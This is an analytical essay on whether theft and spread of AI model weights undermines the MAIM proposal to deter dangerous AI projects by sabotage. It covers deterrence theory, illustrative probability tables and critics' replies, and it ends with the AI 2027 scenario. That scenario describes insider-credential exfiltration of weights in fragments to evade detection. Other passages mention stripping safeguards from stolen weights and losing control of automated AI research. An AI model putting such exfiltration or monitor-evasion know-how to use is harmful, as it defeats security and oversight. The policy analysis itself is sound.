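# Does the Theft of AI Models Make Sabotage of Dangerous AI Projects Futile?

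## The argument in steps, with a worked example

Some strategists expect states to restrain dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) projects by threatening to sabotage them. If a country raced too far ahead or took reckless risks with its systems, a rival would destroy the project with a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed the best-known version of this idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). But if thieves copy a dangerous model and the copies spread, destroying the original project leaves the danger in place, and the threat of sabotage may no longer deter anyone. How serious this problem is depends on who the thieves are, what they can do with their copy, and what the state considering sabotage fears.

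A modern AI model is a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output through an enormous number of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its *weights*. During training, the developer runs the network on a huge amount of data and repeatedly adjusts each weight in whatever direction reduces the errors. Nearly everything the finished model can do comes from these weights, so anyone who has them and suitable chips can run the model.

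Training a model is expensive, but copying its weights is cheap. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the security field, puts the cost of training a frontier model (one at the leading edge of ability) at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, and describes the weights as the end product of that spending. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. A thief can copy them for the price of the drive, and because the original stays where it was, the owner may not notice for some time.

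The thief avoids both the research and the developer's restraints. Many safeguards are in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can remove these safeguards and pass the altered model on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that such people would face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that give companies a reason to deploy their models carefully. However, the thief does not get the developer's staff, chips or next model.

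### What a saboteur wants

Sabotage means the deliberate disruption of another party's AI project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of sabotage from cyberattacks and model poisoning (corrupting a model so that it misbehaves) to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. According to the paper, a state might escalate because it fears that AI will give its rival a strategic advantage, or because it fears that the rival will build a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Theft affects these two fears very differently, as the worked example below shows.

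Ideally the threat of sabotage is enough to dissuade the rival, and the saboteur never has to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours halting frontier AI development, distinguishes two ways a threat can do this. *Deterrence by denial* makes the unwanted action look likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so that an invader would expect to be beaten back. *Deterrence by punishment* threatens costs beyond failure, such as economic sanctions, so that the aggressor would end up worse off even if the action succeeded.

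A threat to wreck a data centre before training finishes is deterrence by denial. It leads the builder to expect to spend the money and get no model. Theft undermines this expectation because a copy of the model may survive elsewhere. Theft does less to weaken deterrence by punishment. Nuclear deterrence rests on punishment, and a state retaliating for a nuclear attack only has to hurt the attacker, not disarm every nuclear power. A state could likewise answer the theft or misuse of a model by striking at things the culprit values, however many other copies exist, provided it can identify the culprit. But MIRI notes that strategists often consider credible denial steadier and less escalatory than punishment, and that a state which fell back on punishment would be threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI.

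### The premises

In steps, the argument that theft makes sabotage futile runs as follows.

1. Thieves obtain the weights of a dangerous model.
2. Copies reach many holders, a *holder* being any state, company or group with a working copy.
3. To remove the danger, a saboteur must disable every holder.
4. No state can disable every holder.
5. So the threat of sabotage is hollow, and it deters no one.

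The claim that thieves will obtain the weights is a forecast. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no confirmed and publicly documented case of weight theft was known as of December 2025. This is fairly weak evidence that none has happened, since a competent intelligence service would keep a successful theft secret. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that security could keep out a superpower. A determined major state could therefore probably steal the weights.

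The argument assumes that a stolen model will spread, which is less certain than it looks. A government that stole its rival's best model would have good reason to keep it to itself. The model spreads if the thief is a criminal who sells copies or an insider who publishes it, or if the government that stole it guards it badly and loses it in turn. So the argument needs a further event after the theft, and how likely that is depends heavily on who the thief is.

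Whether a saboteur must disable every holder depends on the kind of danger. If one surviving copy could help someone engineer a pandemic, disabling nineteen holders out of twenty leaves most of the problem. The argument for futility implicitly assumes a danger like this, where a single surviving holder can cause all the harm. If the harm instead grows with the number of people using the model, disabling each holder removes a share of it, so a partly successful campaign is worth something. With the success rate used below, 0.8 per strike, a campaign against five holders would on average disable four and remove 80 per cent of this second kind of danger.

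The conclusion also shifts to an earlier time, because deterrence works on a developer that has not yet built the dangerous model, when there are no weights to steal. Theft undermines the threat of sabotage only if that developer expects copies to get away before the saboteurs arrive. The developer might even arrange this itself. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, observes that a developer could extract weights from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could. A project that fears attack has a motive to do so and to store copies with allies as insurance.

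### Which holders count, and when

Someone who runs stolen weights gets the abilities the model had on the day of the theft, while the original developer goes on to train something better. Building a successor takes far more *compute* (the chips, and the data centres that house them) than running a copy, and many thieves could not even run a copy for a large number of users. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal post on the motives for such thefts, reckons that a state such as Russia could not compete with OpenAI on price if it sold access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. The number of holders who matter therefore depends on the danger. If the worry is malicious software or help with a pathogen, every holder counts, because a few running copies may be enough. If the worry is a bid for dominance through ever stronger systems, only holders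 with enough compute to train the next model count. Automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their own successors with little human involvement, would blur this distinction somewhat, because a thief could then train a successor without the original developer's engineers, though it would still need the chips.

Who holds copies of a stolen model matters as much as how many do. A rival state has known territory, data centres, an economy and officials who can be contacted. Others can negotiate with it or threaten it even after it has a copy, because punishment can still hurt it. A criminal or terrorist group is much harder to target or deter because it may run its copy on a small amount of rented or hidden hardware, owns little that a government could threaten, and may not mind retaliation. Such a group is also the least able of the holders to build a successor model. The futility argument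 therefore applies well to non-state holders when the danger is misuse, but barely applies to them when the danger is a race to build more advanced models.

Finally, the timing of the strike matters. Before any theft, a saboteur faces one developer at sites that intelligence services can try to locate. After copies have spread to malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes very hard, as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) acknowledges in recommending that authorities stop dangerous models from being trained at all. This difficulty may begin even before a theft. *The Closing Window* points out that ordinary training already places many copies of the weights on different chips and saves numerous checkpoints (intermediate versions). Even a developer that deleted everything might be unable to prove it to other governments, since nobody has solved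 the problem of verifying deletion. The paper concludes that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, other states would need at a minimum to monitor what the developer's chips are running. A raid after training ends may destroy a great deal of equipment and leave the model intact.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative; nobody has measured them. Suppose that a strike on one holder succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance of disabling all *n* holders is then 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.80 for one holder, 0.33 for five and 0.012 for twenty. Better weapons would have to be nearly perfect to restore the original 0.80, with each strike succeeding about 96 per cent of the time against five holders and about 99 per cent against twenty.

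Suppose the state considering sabotage values removing the danger at 100, in arbitrary units, and would lose 40 from a campaign of strikes through spending, retaliation and diplomatic damage. The campaign is worthwhile if the chance of complete success, multiplied by the value of removing the danger, exceeds 40.

| Situation | Holders to disable | Chance of disabling all | Size of the danger | Expected danger removed | Worth a cost of 40? |
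|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 1 | 0.80 | 100 | 80 | Yes |
| Five holders | 5 | 0.33 | 100 | 33 | No |
| Twenty holders | 20 | 0.012 | 100 | about 1 | No |
| Twenty holders, only two able to build a successor | 2 | 0.64 | 100 | 64 | Yes |
| Striker has its own copy | 1 | 0.80 | 30 | 24 | No |

With these values, strikes are barely worthwhile against four holders (a 0.41 chance of success, worth 41) and not worthwhile against five. The spread of the model can therefore undermine the threat of sabotage long before it is worldwide, as the futility argument claims.

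The fourth row shows that the result depends on the kind of danger. Here twenty holders can run the model, but the state fears a successor, which only two holders have the means to build. Disabling both has a 0.64 chance of success, so sabotage is worthwhile again. This result assumes a flat cost of 40, which is fair if the cost is mostly political and the state incurs it once for having attacked at all. If each strike costs 40, the total is 80 and sabotage is no longer worthwhile. The case for striking a short list of capable holders therefore depends on strikes being low in cost as well as accurate, which in practice favours covert sabotage over missiles.

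### When sabotage is needless

In the last row of the table, sabotage would still work, but the danger has shrunk. Suppose 70 of the original 100 was fear that the rival would use its lead to dominate, and 30 was fear that the rival would lose control of its own system. If the fearful state steals a copy for itself, the lead largely disappears and 30 remains. A strike that succeeds four times in five now removes 24 on average, less than the 40 the state would lose by striking, so it does not strike. Sabotage here is needless rather than futile, and a government that confused the two would draw the wrong lesson, because a state that finds sabotage futile still faces the whole danger and has to look for another remedy.

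The forecaster Peter Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that theft could keep China competitive with the United States, which gives China less to fear from an American lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers what theft means for the leader. It argues that theft and sabotage, or the threat of them, make a large lead harder to gain, which weakens the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across the board). The paper grants that its considerations are not conclusive, since much depends on whether AI ends up favouring attackers or defenders in cybersecurity.

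A stolen copy reduces a state's fear of its rival's lead, but it doesn't protect the state from a rival's runaway system. If the split is reversed, so that 30 of the 100 is fear of dominance and 70 is fear of an accident, a state with its own copy still faces a danger of 70. A strike then removes 56 of that and is worthwhile. The chance of an accident presumably also rises if many holders are experimenting with the same model.

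A stolen copy also becomes outdated. *Against racing to AGI* notes that an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI rapidly enables the next, could quickly open a wide gap between competitors. A state reassured by its copy in January might find by summer that the original developer was several generations ahead, and would then fear that lead as much as it did before the theft.

### The closing window

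In the argument so far, theft has either weakened the threat of sabotage or removed the reason for it. Theft can also hasten an attack if the fearful state expects it to happen.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) offers an account of why states fight in such circumstances. War kills people and destroys resources, so for any dispute there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they may still fight is that neither can bind itself to keep the settlement. The rival of a growing state would accept today's terms if they were sure to last, but the growing state will want better terms once it is stronger, and no higher authority can hold it to the old bargain. This *commitment problem* can make a *preventive strike*, an attack that stops a rival from gaining a future capability, rational for the declining state. That state may strike even if it does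 not expect an invasion, because it fears the concessions its stronger rival could later extract in peacetime.

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism beneath several kinds of war and traced it to shifts of power that are both large and rapid. His version of Fearon's model yields a simple threshold. Let Δ be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war, and let *d* be the fraction of the disputed prize that fighting destroys. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state is sure to prefer war now when

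Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

A war that destroyed a tenth of the prize would become attractive once the expected shift exceeded about 11 percentage points. If it destroyed three tenths, the threshold would be about 43 points. Slow shifts are less dangerous because the rising state can appease its rival with small concessions over time.

The spread of stolen weights suddenly reduces a state's power to sabotage. Suppose the state in the worked example is now unsure about the rival's project. It sees a 0.6 chance that the project is dangerous, with the danger worth 100, and a 0.4 chance that it is harmless. It will know which in a year, and no catastrophe will happen before then. Striking today is worth 0.8 × 60 − 40, or 8. If the project will still be the only holder next year, the state does better to wait and strike only if the danger proves real, which is worth 0.6 × (80 − 40), or 24. If the state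 expects copies to have reached five holders by then, it strikes today, because a strike next year would remove only 33 of the danger at a cost of 40 and waiting is therefore worth nothing. In this example, the state switches to striking today once it thinks spread is more than two-thirds likely. It then attacks a project that has a 0.4 chance of being harmless, though it would have preferred to learn more first.

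Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivals to act while they still can. The developer cannot easily talk them out of it, because even if it sincerely promises to guard its weights, it cannot guarantee what thieves will do.

Fearon's model suggests that a rising state can sometimes avoid attack by giving away part of the source of its new strength. The European great powers did something like this when a state that had gained territory let the others make compensating gains. Theft of an AI model also transfers part of the source of strength, but without the owner's consent. If the state that fears the owner's rise steals the model itself, it has less reason to strike, whereas the prospect of theft by third parties shortens the time in which a strike can work. Which effect is stronger depends on who steals the model first.

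Support for the closing-window argument is mixed. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to a race for superintelligence, finds a significant risk of war before any state reaches the goal and attributes most of that risk to commitment problems. Fearon's own illustration is Germany in 1914, where fear of growing Russian strength made leaders much more willing to risk war. But they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, so he doubts that preventive logic produced the war by itself. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro later argued that the classic commitment problem cannot by itself explain preventive war, and that uncertainty about what the rising state is doing has to be part of the explanation. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a summary of their article, gives their main case: the United States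 invaded Iraq in 2003 over a nuclear programme that did not exist. Their critique offers limited reassurance about AI, because that uncertainty is likely to be present. Model weights, unlike nuclear tests, leave no crater or radioactive trace, and a state trying to judge whether a rival has built, lost or stolen a dangerous model will usually be guessing.

### Where the assumptions fail

The example assumed that a successful strike removes the danger for good. MIRI doubts this, because developers track a model's performance closely during training and can restore the last sound version after an attack. Data centres are also so numerous and varied that strikes would probably slow a project but not stop it. If a successful strike removes only half the danger because the project recovers, a strike before the theft is worth 0.8 × 50, or 40, which only equals its cost. On this view, sabotage was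 of doubtful value even without theft.

The example also assumed that the saboteur knows where the holders are, but when theft is secret, it can never be sure that it has found them all. Suppose it has identified the two that can build a successor, and a hidden third may exist. The chance of a third reduces the expected gain of 64 by the same percentage, and the campaign is no longer worthwhile once that chance exceeds three in eight.

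The assumption that strikes succeed or fail independently can be wrong in either direction. A strike warns the remaining targets. If the success rate against the second builder drops to 0.5 because it has moved its chips underground, the chance of disabling both falls to 0.40 and the campaign only breaks even. But holders may also share a weakness, in which case spreading the model among them may no longer protect it. Suppose all twenty depend on chips from one supplier, and a single action, such as a remote command that locks the chips, works with probability 0.8. The chance of disabling all twenty is then 0.8 instead of 0.012, and the expected gain is back at 80. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that few companies make advanced AI chips and that chips could possibly be locked from a distance. MIRI would move the red line back to chip fabrication or to the concentration of compute in data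 centres, partly because outsiders can watch those more easily than software. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists a related measure, models that can run only on particular hardware, so that leaked weights are of little use without it.

This exception has limits. A remote lock works only on chips whose makers built it in. Cutting off the supply of new chips hinders anyone who wants to train a successor but leaves installed machines running, so it does little against a group that needs only one working copy of the model. Only a state with influence over the chip supplier can use these methods, and a rival's chips may come from the rival's own allies.

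## The proposal for deterrence by sabotage and its critics

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, proposed MAIM in a March 2025 paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They consider a state whose rival is close to building *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps become strong enough to dictate to everyone else. They conclude that a great power will disable the project rather than wait to find out which happens.

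In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a rival could be dangerous even if it kept control of its AI. They say that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and that these might include missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. States often live beside stronger neighbours, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider ordinary military inferiority harmful but bearable. They think this much larger disadvantage would be unbearable. A promise to use the system peacefully would run into the commitment problem.

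They expect a lead of this size to come from automated AI research, which they distinguish from today's use of AI to help human researchers. Hendrycks's example is a fleet of thousands of AIs developing the next generation on their own. If research sped up enormously, a lead of a few months could become a very large lead in ability. With little human oversight, it would also be easy to lose control during that time. Automated research could therefore lead to either of the outcomes that the watching state fears, and it is the activity that MAIM is mainly meant to deter.

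The threatened measures escalate in steps. First, intelligence services spy on the rival's project. Next, insiders or hackers covertly sabotage the training of its models. Open cyberattacks follow, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities that threaten targets unconnected with AI. David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI essay, sees two advantages in escalating gradually. The rival can back down before the damage grows, and the saboteur, who cannot know beforehand which methods will work, can try the mild ones first.

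The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which each nuclear superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. But MAD works through retaliation, while MAIM works by interfering with a project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja think American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme are the closer parallel. They also think AI projects are easy targets, because frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are hard to bury, given how much heat they produce. They add that security at most AI companies is lax and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

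For these reasons, Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM already describes the situation of the AI powers. They also recommend it, and critics have had some trouble distinguishing the description from the recommendation.

Frightened governments might strike early on poor information, so the proposal includes measures to reduce that risk. Governments would explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would put large data centres far from cities. They would tie the threat of sabotage to particular activities, above all automated research, and refine those red lines in talks. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. The strangest request is that states not harden their AI projects heavily against attack, because a project that nobody could sabotage would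 alarm everyone else. Each state would therefore leave some of its most valuable assets exposed.

### Theft as a form of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues include the theft of weights among the covert actions on their escalation ladder, even though theft leaves the developer's model working. A commenter defending MAIM beneath Wildeford's article argued that the danger to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's. Because theft narrows that gap, the commenter reasoned, stealing weights is "arguably a type of maiming attack".

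Theft can also deter, because rivals have less reason to race if they expect their models to be stolen. This is deterrence by denial, although the thief denies its rival the exclusive lead, not the model. Theft kills nobody and is hard to detect. It also lets the thief examine the rival's system directly, which should make its later judgements about whether to escalate better informed.

But theft adds a working system, while the other kinds of sabotage on the ladder reduce the number of such systems or at least keep it from growing. A state that climbs the ladder in order will steal the model before it considers destroying a data centre, and by then the model will exist in at least two countries, including its own. The thief may be comfortable with that, but a third country that mainly worries about somebody losing control of such a system will have two governments to restrain.

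### The condition on who holds the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues aim deterrence by sabotage at rival states and do not claim that it can restrain everyone. They write that MAIM requires destabilising capabilities to be "restricted to rational actors". Their strategy has two other parts, competitiveness and nonproliferation. Competitiveness means building up a country's own economic and military strength through AI. Nonproliferation is aimed at rogue actors such as terrorists, and consists of tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models.

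*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, already accepts that threats of sabotage cannot restrain a terrorist group with a stolen model, and it divides its strategy into deterrence and nonproliferation for that reason. It has a weaker answer to the criticism that MAIM would break down once weights had spread to such groups, because its only reply, in the part on nonproliferation, is that the weights will not spread. MAIM's success therefore depends on the success of a separate policy. That policy has little room for error, since the paper regards the public release of a model's weights as irreversible, whereas deterrence between states can fail in a small way and recover.

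The two parts also interfere with each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for security that stops criminals and terrorists, and accepts that a superpower will get through. Once a superpower has stolen the weights, keeping them from terrorists also depends on how well that superpower guards its copy. The developer has no control over that and may not even know about the theft. MAIM could survive a theft by Chinese intelligence and still fail because a criminal gang then stole the weights from China.

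Defenders of MAIM can fairly argue that it still works if a second or third government obtains the weights, because other states can still threaten that government. It fails if the weights reach someone outside government who can do catastrophic harm with a single copy. Sabotage also helps limit proliferation, because nobody can steal a model whose training failed. On this reading, the proposal accepts the futility argument for such holders but assumes that governments can keep the weights from them. Whether that assumption is sound depends on how often weights leak beyond governments, a factual question that cannot be answered with deterrence theory.

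### The critics' case

Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, first doubt that anyone will gain a decisive lead. Progress may stay gradual, as it was from 2022 to 2025, when they estimate China was only about six months behind the United States, and theft could keep the gap small. Even a much weaker state might protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. If they are right, MAIM has little purpose, since no project would threaten a rival's survival in the way the proposal assumes. The commenter answered that a gap of several months can be small today but very large once research is automated, when each month produces far more progress.

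The two also doubt that sabotage would last. The victim can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move training to another site, and new methods may let developers spread training across many places. Abecassis makes this argument most forcefully. He notes that a spoiled model is easy to restore, and that a cyberweapon would have trouble reaching machines of different makes under different operators before somebody switched off the power. Even Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, reached only a fraction of its possible targets. He concludes that a delay matters little compared with the prize of world dominance. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, neither side managed to halt the other.

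In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), three analysts at the American research institute RAND, questioned whether the threat would change anyone's behaviour. They observed that a state loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers the attack, so it may as well carry on.

Some algebra shows how much force this has. Let *V* be the value to the builder of finishing, *c* the money it still has to spend and *p* the chance that sabotage stops the project for good. If sabotage is the only penalty, the builder carries on whenever

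(1 − *p*)*V* > *c*.

The threat can work because a builder who gives in saves the remaining cost, *c*. But if finishing is worth 1,000 and *c* is 100, the builder will give up only if sabotage is more than 90% likely to succeed. The more finishing is worth, the closer that threshold gets to 100%. If sabotage only delays the project, as Abecassis believes, its probability of success, *p*, is nearly zero, and the threat has little effect unless the saboteur adds punishment.

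The RAND analysts also thought the threat hard to believe. According to Mazarr's later summary in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to block it altogether. Since nobody would know when the critical moment had arrived, each side would watch the other with near paranoia, in what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Wildeford and Delaney add that the saboteur can also be deterred. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a Chinese leader would have to consider that possibility before ordering a cyberattack on an American AI project.

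AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress reliably than *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, admits. Abecassis explains part of the reason. Training improves many abilities at once, so a model trained to write better software may also turn out to be a better AI researcher. Developers cannot predict these abilities well, and a finished model can gain more from later training or better tools. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes inspections, which it says states could demand under threat of sabotage. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs to see the red line before it can credibly threaten to act on it.

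He organises his critique around seven conditions that deterrence has to meet. The table lists them alongside his doubts about MAIM, and the last column adds what changes if many parties hold a dangerous model.

| Condition for deterrence | MIRI's doubt about MAIM | Effect of many holders |
|---|---|---|
| The rival cannot do the dangerous thing without crossing the red line | Automated research may come too late, with the rival almost finished | Worse for misuse: a holder can do harm with a stolen copy and no research |
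| Others can monitor the red line | Foreign abilities are hard to judge and keep growing after training | Worse: the saboteur may not know who the holders are |
| The deterring state can communicate the line clearly | Progress comes in small steps, none of them an obvious violation | Worse for hidden groups, similar for states |
| It has the means to carry out the threat | Sabotage slows a project without guaranteeing failure | Worse: each extra holder is another target |
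| It has the will to carry out the threat | Open attacks risk escalation | Worse if some holders are allies or neutral countries |
| The threatened cost exceeds the expected gain | The prize may be world dominance | Better: an ability that others share is a smaller prize |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Fear, ambition or domestic politics may overrule caution | Worse if holders include groups with little to lose |

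### Delaney's estimates

After the reply to critics appeared, Delaney, one of those critics, estimated the probabilities involved. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* takes the United States as the leader and China as the possible saboteur, and considers three claims, each conditional on the ones before it. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China will believe it would lose its great-power standing, or its regime, if the United States alone had superintelligence. He gives a 60 per cent chance that China would then attack and set American AI back by half a year or more, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then yield rather than fight a world war. The probability of all three is about 25 per cent.

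These are one analyst's judgements, and the product depends on what he counts as success. Because his second claim includes the half-year delay, the first two claims imply a 42 per cent chance that sabotage delays the United States by that much. The 25 per cent is the chance that this happens and Washington then gives way. Readers who saw in the earlier article's title that sabotage probably won't work might have expected a lower chance of such a delay.

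He presents theft as a reason for China to hold back. A country that trails in AI but can copy the leader's weights late in the race may never face a large gap, and so has no reason to attack. This is consistent with his first claim, since China could dread an American monopoly and also feel confident of preventing one by stealing. As a counterpoint, he notes that China has less compute, so the same model might not make it an equal.

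If reliance on theft halved the chance that China attacks, from 60 to 30 per cent, his total would fall to about 13 per cent because China would no longer need sabotage. The total could fall by the same amount if copies had spread to parties that China could not reach, which would make sabotage futile. Readers cannot tell from a single probability for MAIM which of these has happened.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. The possibility of theft therefore gives such a state a reason not to start a war yet. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to turn to sabotage, because it is less likely to be able to compete.

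### The reply

Hendrycks wrote the September 2025 reply with Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, and published it in *AI Frontiers*, which he edits. In much of it, they argue that critics blamed MAIM for dangers that belong to the race itself. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs, they say, would tempt states to strike even if nobody had proposed a doctrine, and the proposal's measures are meant to make that temptation less dangerous. The RAND authors had called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that description better fits a bid for total dominance.

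They also argue that MAIM should not be judged by its resemblance to MAD. In their view, it needs no surviving arsenal, because it involves no retaliation, and the victim need not know who carried out the sabotage, because the prospect of losing the project is what deters. The first point is sound. The second fits badly with their claim that early, limited sabotage signals to a rival that it has crossed a line, since the rival would need to know who sent the signal. A training run that fails for no visible reason may look like a software fault, and a government that cannot tell whether Beijing or Moscow was responsible cannot negotiate a settlement with either.

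They are more persuasive on red lines. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Deterrence can also work when the lines are vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Outsiders do not know exactly where the threshold lies, but no rival has brought down the American power grid. If automated research came too late to serve as a warning, inspections could support an earlier red line.

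Proponents argue that sabotage is worthwhile even if it merely delays a project, as critics claim. A rival determined to race at all costs would still have to spend money on protecting its project that it could have spent on research. It might choose safer methods if the threat applied mainly to the riskiest ones. If it ignored every warning and refused to back down, others would have good evidence of its intentions before considering more severe measures.

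### Which points survive many holders

How much time sabotage gains depends on how soon the next project would finish. Suppose the leading project would complete its automated research in month 12 and sabotage adds nine months. If nobody else has its model, the world gains nine months. If another state has stolen the model and would finish in month 18 because it has fewer chips, the gain is six months. If a third holder would finish in month 14, the gain falls to two months, and the saboteur has to delay all three projects to recover the full nine. Sabotaging only the leader can also change who is ahead. If the saboteur is the state that would finish in month 18, it is now three months ahead of its victim, which then has the same motive for sabotage that the saboteur had.

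So the reply's claim that slowing a rival is useful holds up well between two powers but weakens as the number of capable holders grows. The claim would be stronger again if a single action, such as cutting off a chip supplier they all depend on, slowed them all.

Model theft weakens the proposal's focus on automated AI research less than it weakens the rest. Automated research requires hardware on a scale that a criminal group is unlikely to have, so even after a wide leak, few parties should be able to attempt it. A threat against a specific activity also covers new holders of a model without fresh negotiation, because the same rule applies to every state. However, a stolen model good enough to do AI research would let states with large data centres but no serious AI programme attempt it too, so a single leak could add several states to the list of capable parties.

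The spread of AI models strengthens the critics' practical arguments most. A victim of sabotage can rebuild more easily if it can restore its model from an ally's copy. Hitting hundreds of targets in one country was already implausible, and now some of the targets are in other countries. The fear that a false alarm could start a conflict also grows, because two rival states need only two intelligence efforts to watch each other, while five states that all distrust one another need twenty, and any of the twenty could produce the false alarm.

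Theft, however, weakens the critics' argument about the size of the prize. In the earlier calculation, the builder stood to gain 1,000, had 100 left to spend and faced an 80% chance that sabotage would succeed. Carrying on was worth 200 to it, so the threat failed. If the builder expects its rival to steal the finished model, and a shared superintelligence is worth only 400 to it, carrying on is worth 80. That is less than the 100 it would cost, so the same threat succeeds. If the builder also keeps a backup copy with an ally, and this lowers the chance of stopping the project for good from 80% to 64%, carrying on is worth 144 even with the smaller prize, and the project goes ahead. Theft by the rival the builder most fears therefore strengthens deterrence, while backup copies held by allies weaken it, even though both increase the number of copies.

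The calculation assumes that states race for gain. If the builder races mainly out of fear that another state will get there first, the spread of a model reassures it less, because each new holder is another state that might do so.

### Resilience instead of sabotage

Some of the RAND critics have since offered alternatives. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no single moment offers total dominance. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, gather better intelligence on each other's progress, and invest enough to stay roughly level. His approach centres on *resilience*, the capacity to absorb attacks and keep going, which requires protected infrastructure, much stronger cybersecurity, and populations and services prepared for disruption. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI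 Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to make the American AI industry harder to disrupt, inspired by the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the cold war.

Mazarr contradicts MAIM on a central point. He would hide, disperse and harden AI infrastructure so that nobody could gain by striking it, while Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive and heavily protected race would invite panic. Both positions have merit, because a state that knows its own project will survive has less reason to strike first, but one that can neither see nor reach its rival's project has more reason to strike before the rival's defenses are finished. Which response is more likely depends largely on whether the state expects a sudden leap in AI capabilities. Mazarr concedes that leaders who expected one might be tempted to act as MAIM predicts, whether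 or not they were right.

Resilience works better than sabotage when many actors have dangerous models. A water system that can withstand an AI-assisted cyberattack is useful whether the attacker is a superpower, a gang or a lone student with a downloaded model, and the defender does not need to know who is attacking. Mazarr expects most hostile misuse to come from individuals and groups rather than great powers, and he suggests that Washington and Beijing coordinate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

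His other measures are less robust. A mutual promise between two governments does not bind a third that has stolen the weights, and spreading AI infrastructure over more sites could give thieves more places to look for them. Resilience also does little against the danger that one holder trains a far more capable successor and loses control of it. Stopping the project still has an advantage over preparing for the consequences there, provided there are few enough projects to stop.

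## A scenario of theft followed by sabotage: AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the development of superhuman AI as a month-by-month story in which China steals an American model and the United States tries to sabotage China's AI project. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors follow two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, as OpenBrain trains a series of models called Agent-0 to Agent-5. They track the pace with a multiplier, which is how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress, meaning the discovery of better training methods. With a multiplier of 3, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

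### The theft

In mid-2026 China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, and its best models trail OpenBrain's by about six months. Its spies routinely collect research secrets, but the weights are harder to steal because they are a file of several terabytes on a secure server. Chinese planners think they may get only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its security. They can steal Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk being unable to steal it.

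They wait, and in February 2027 they take Agent-2, which OpenBrain has kept for internal use. The model triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress and hacks almost as well as the best humans. Using an insider's credentials, the attackers copy the weights in fragments from about 25 servers, so that no single server sends out a conspicuous amount of data. The transfer takes less than two hours. A monitoring system that runs on Agent-1 flags the traffic, and OpenBrain tells the White House. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails because it has waited too long and has not infiltrated the right places.

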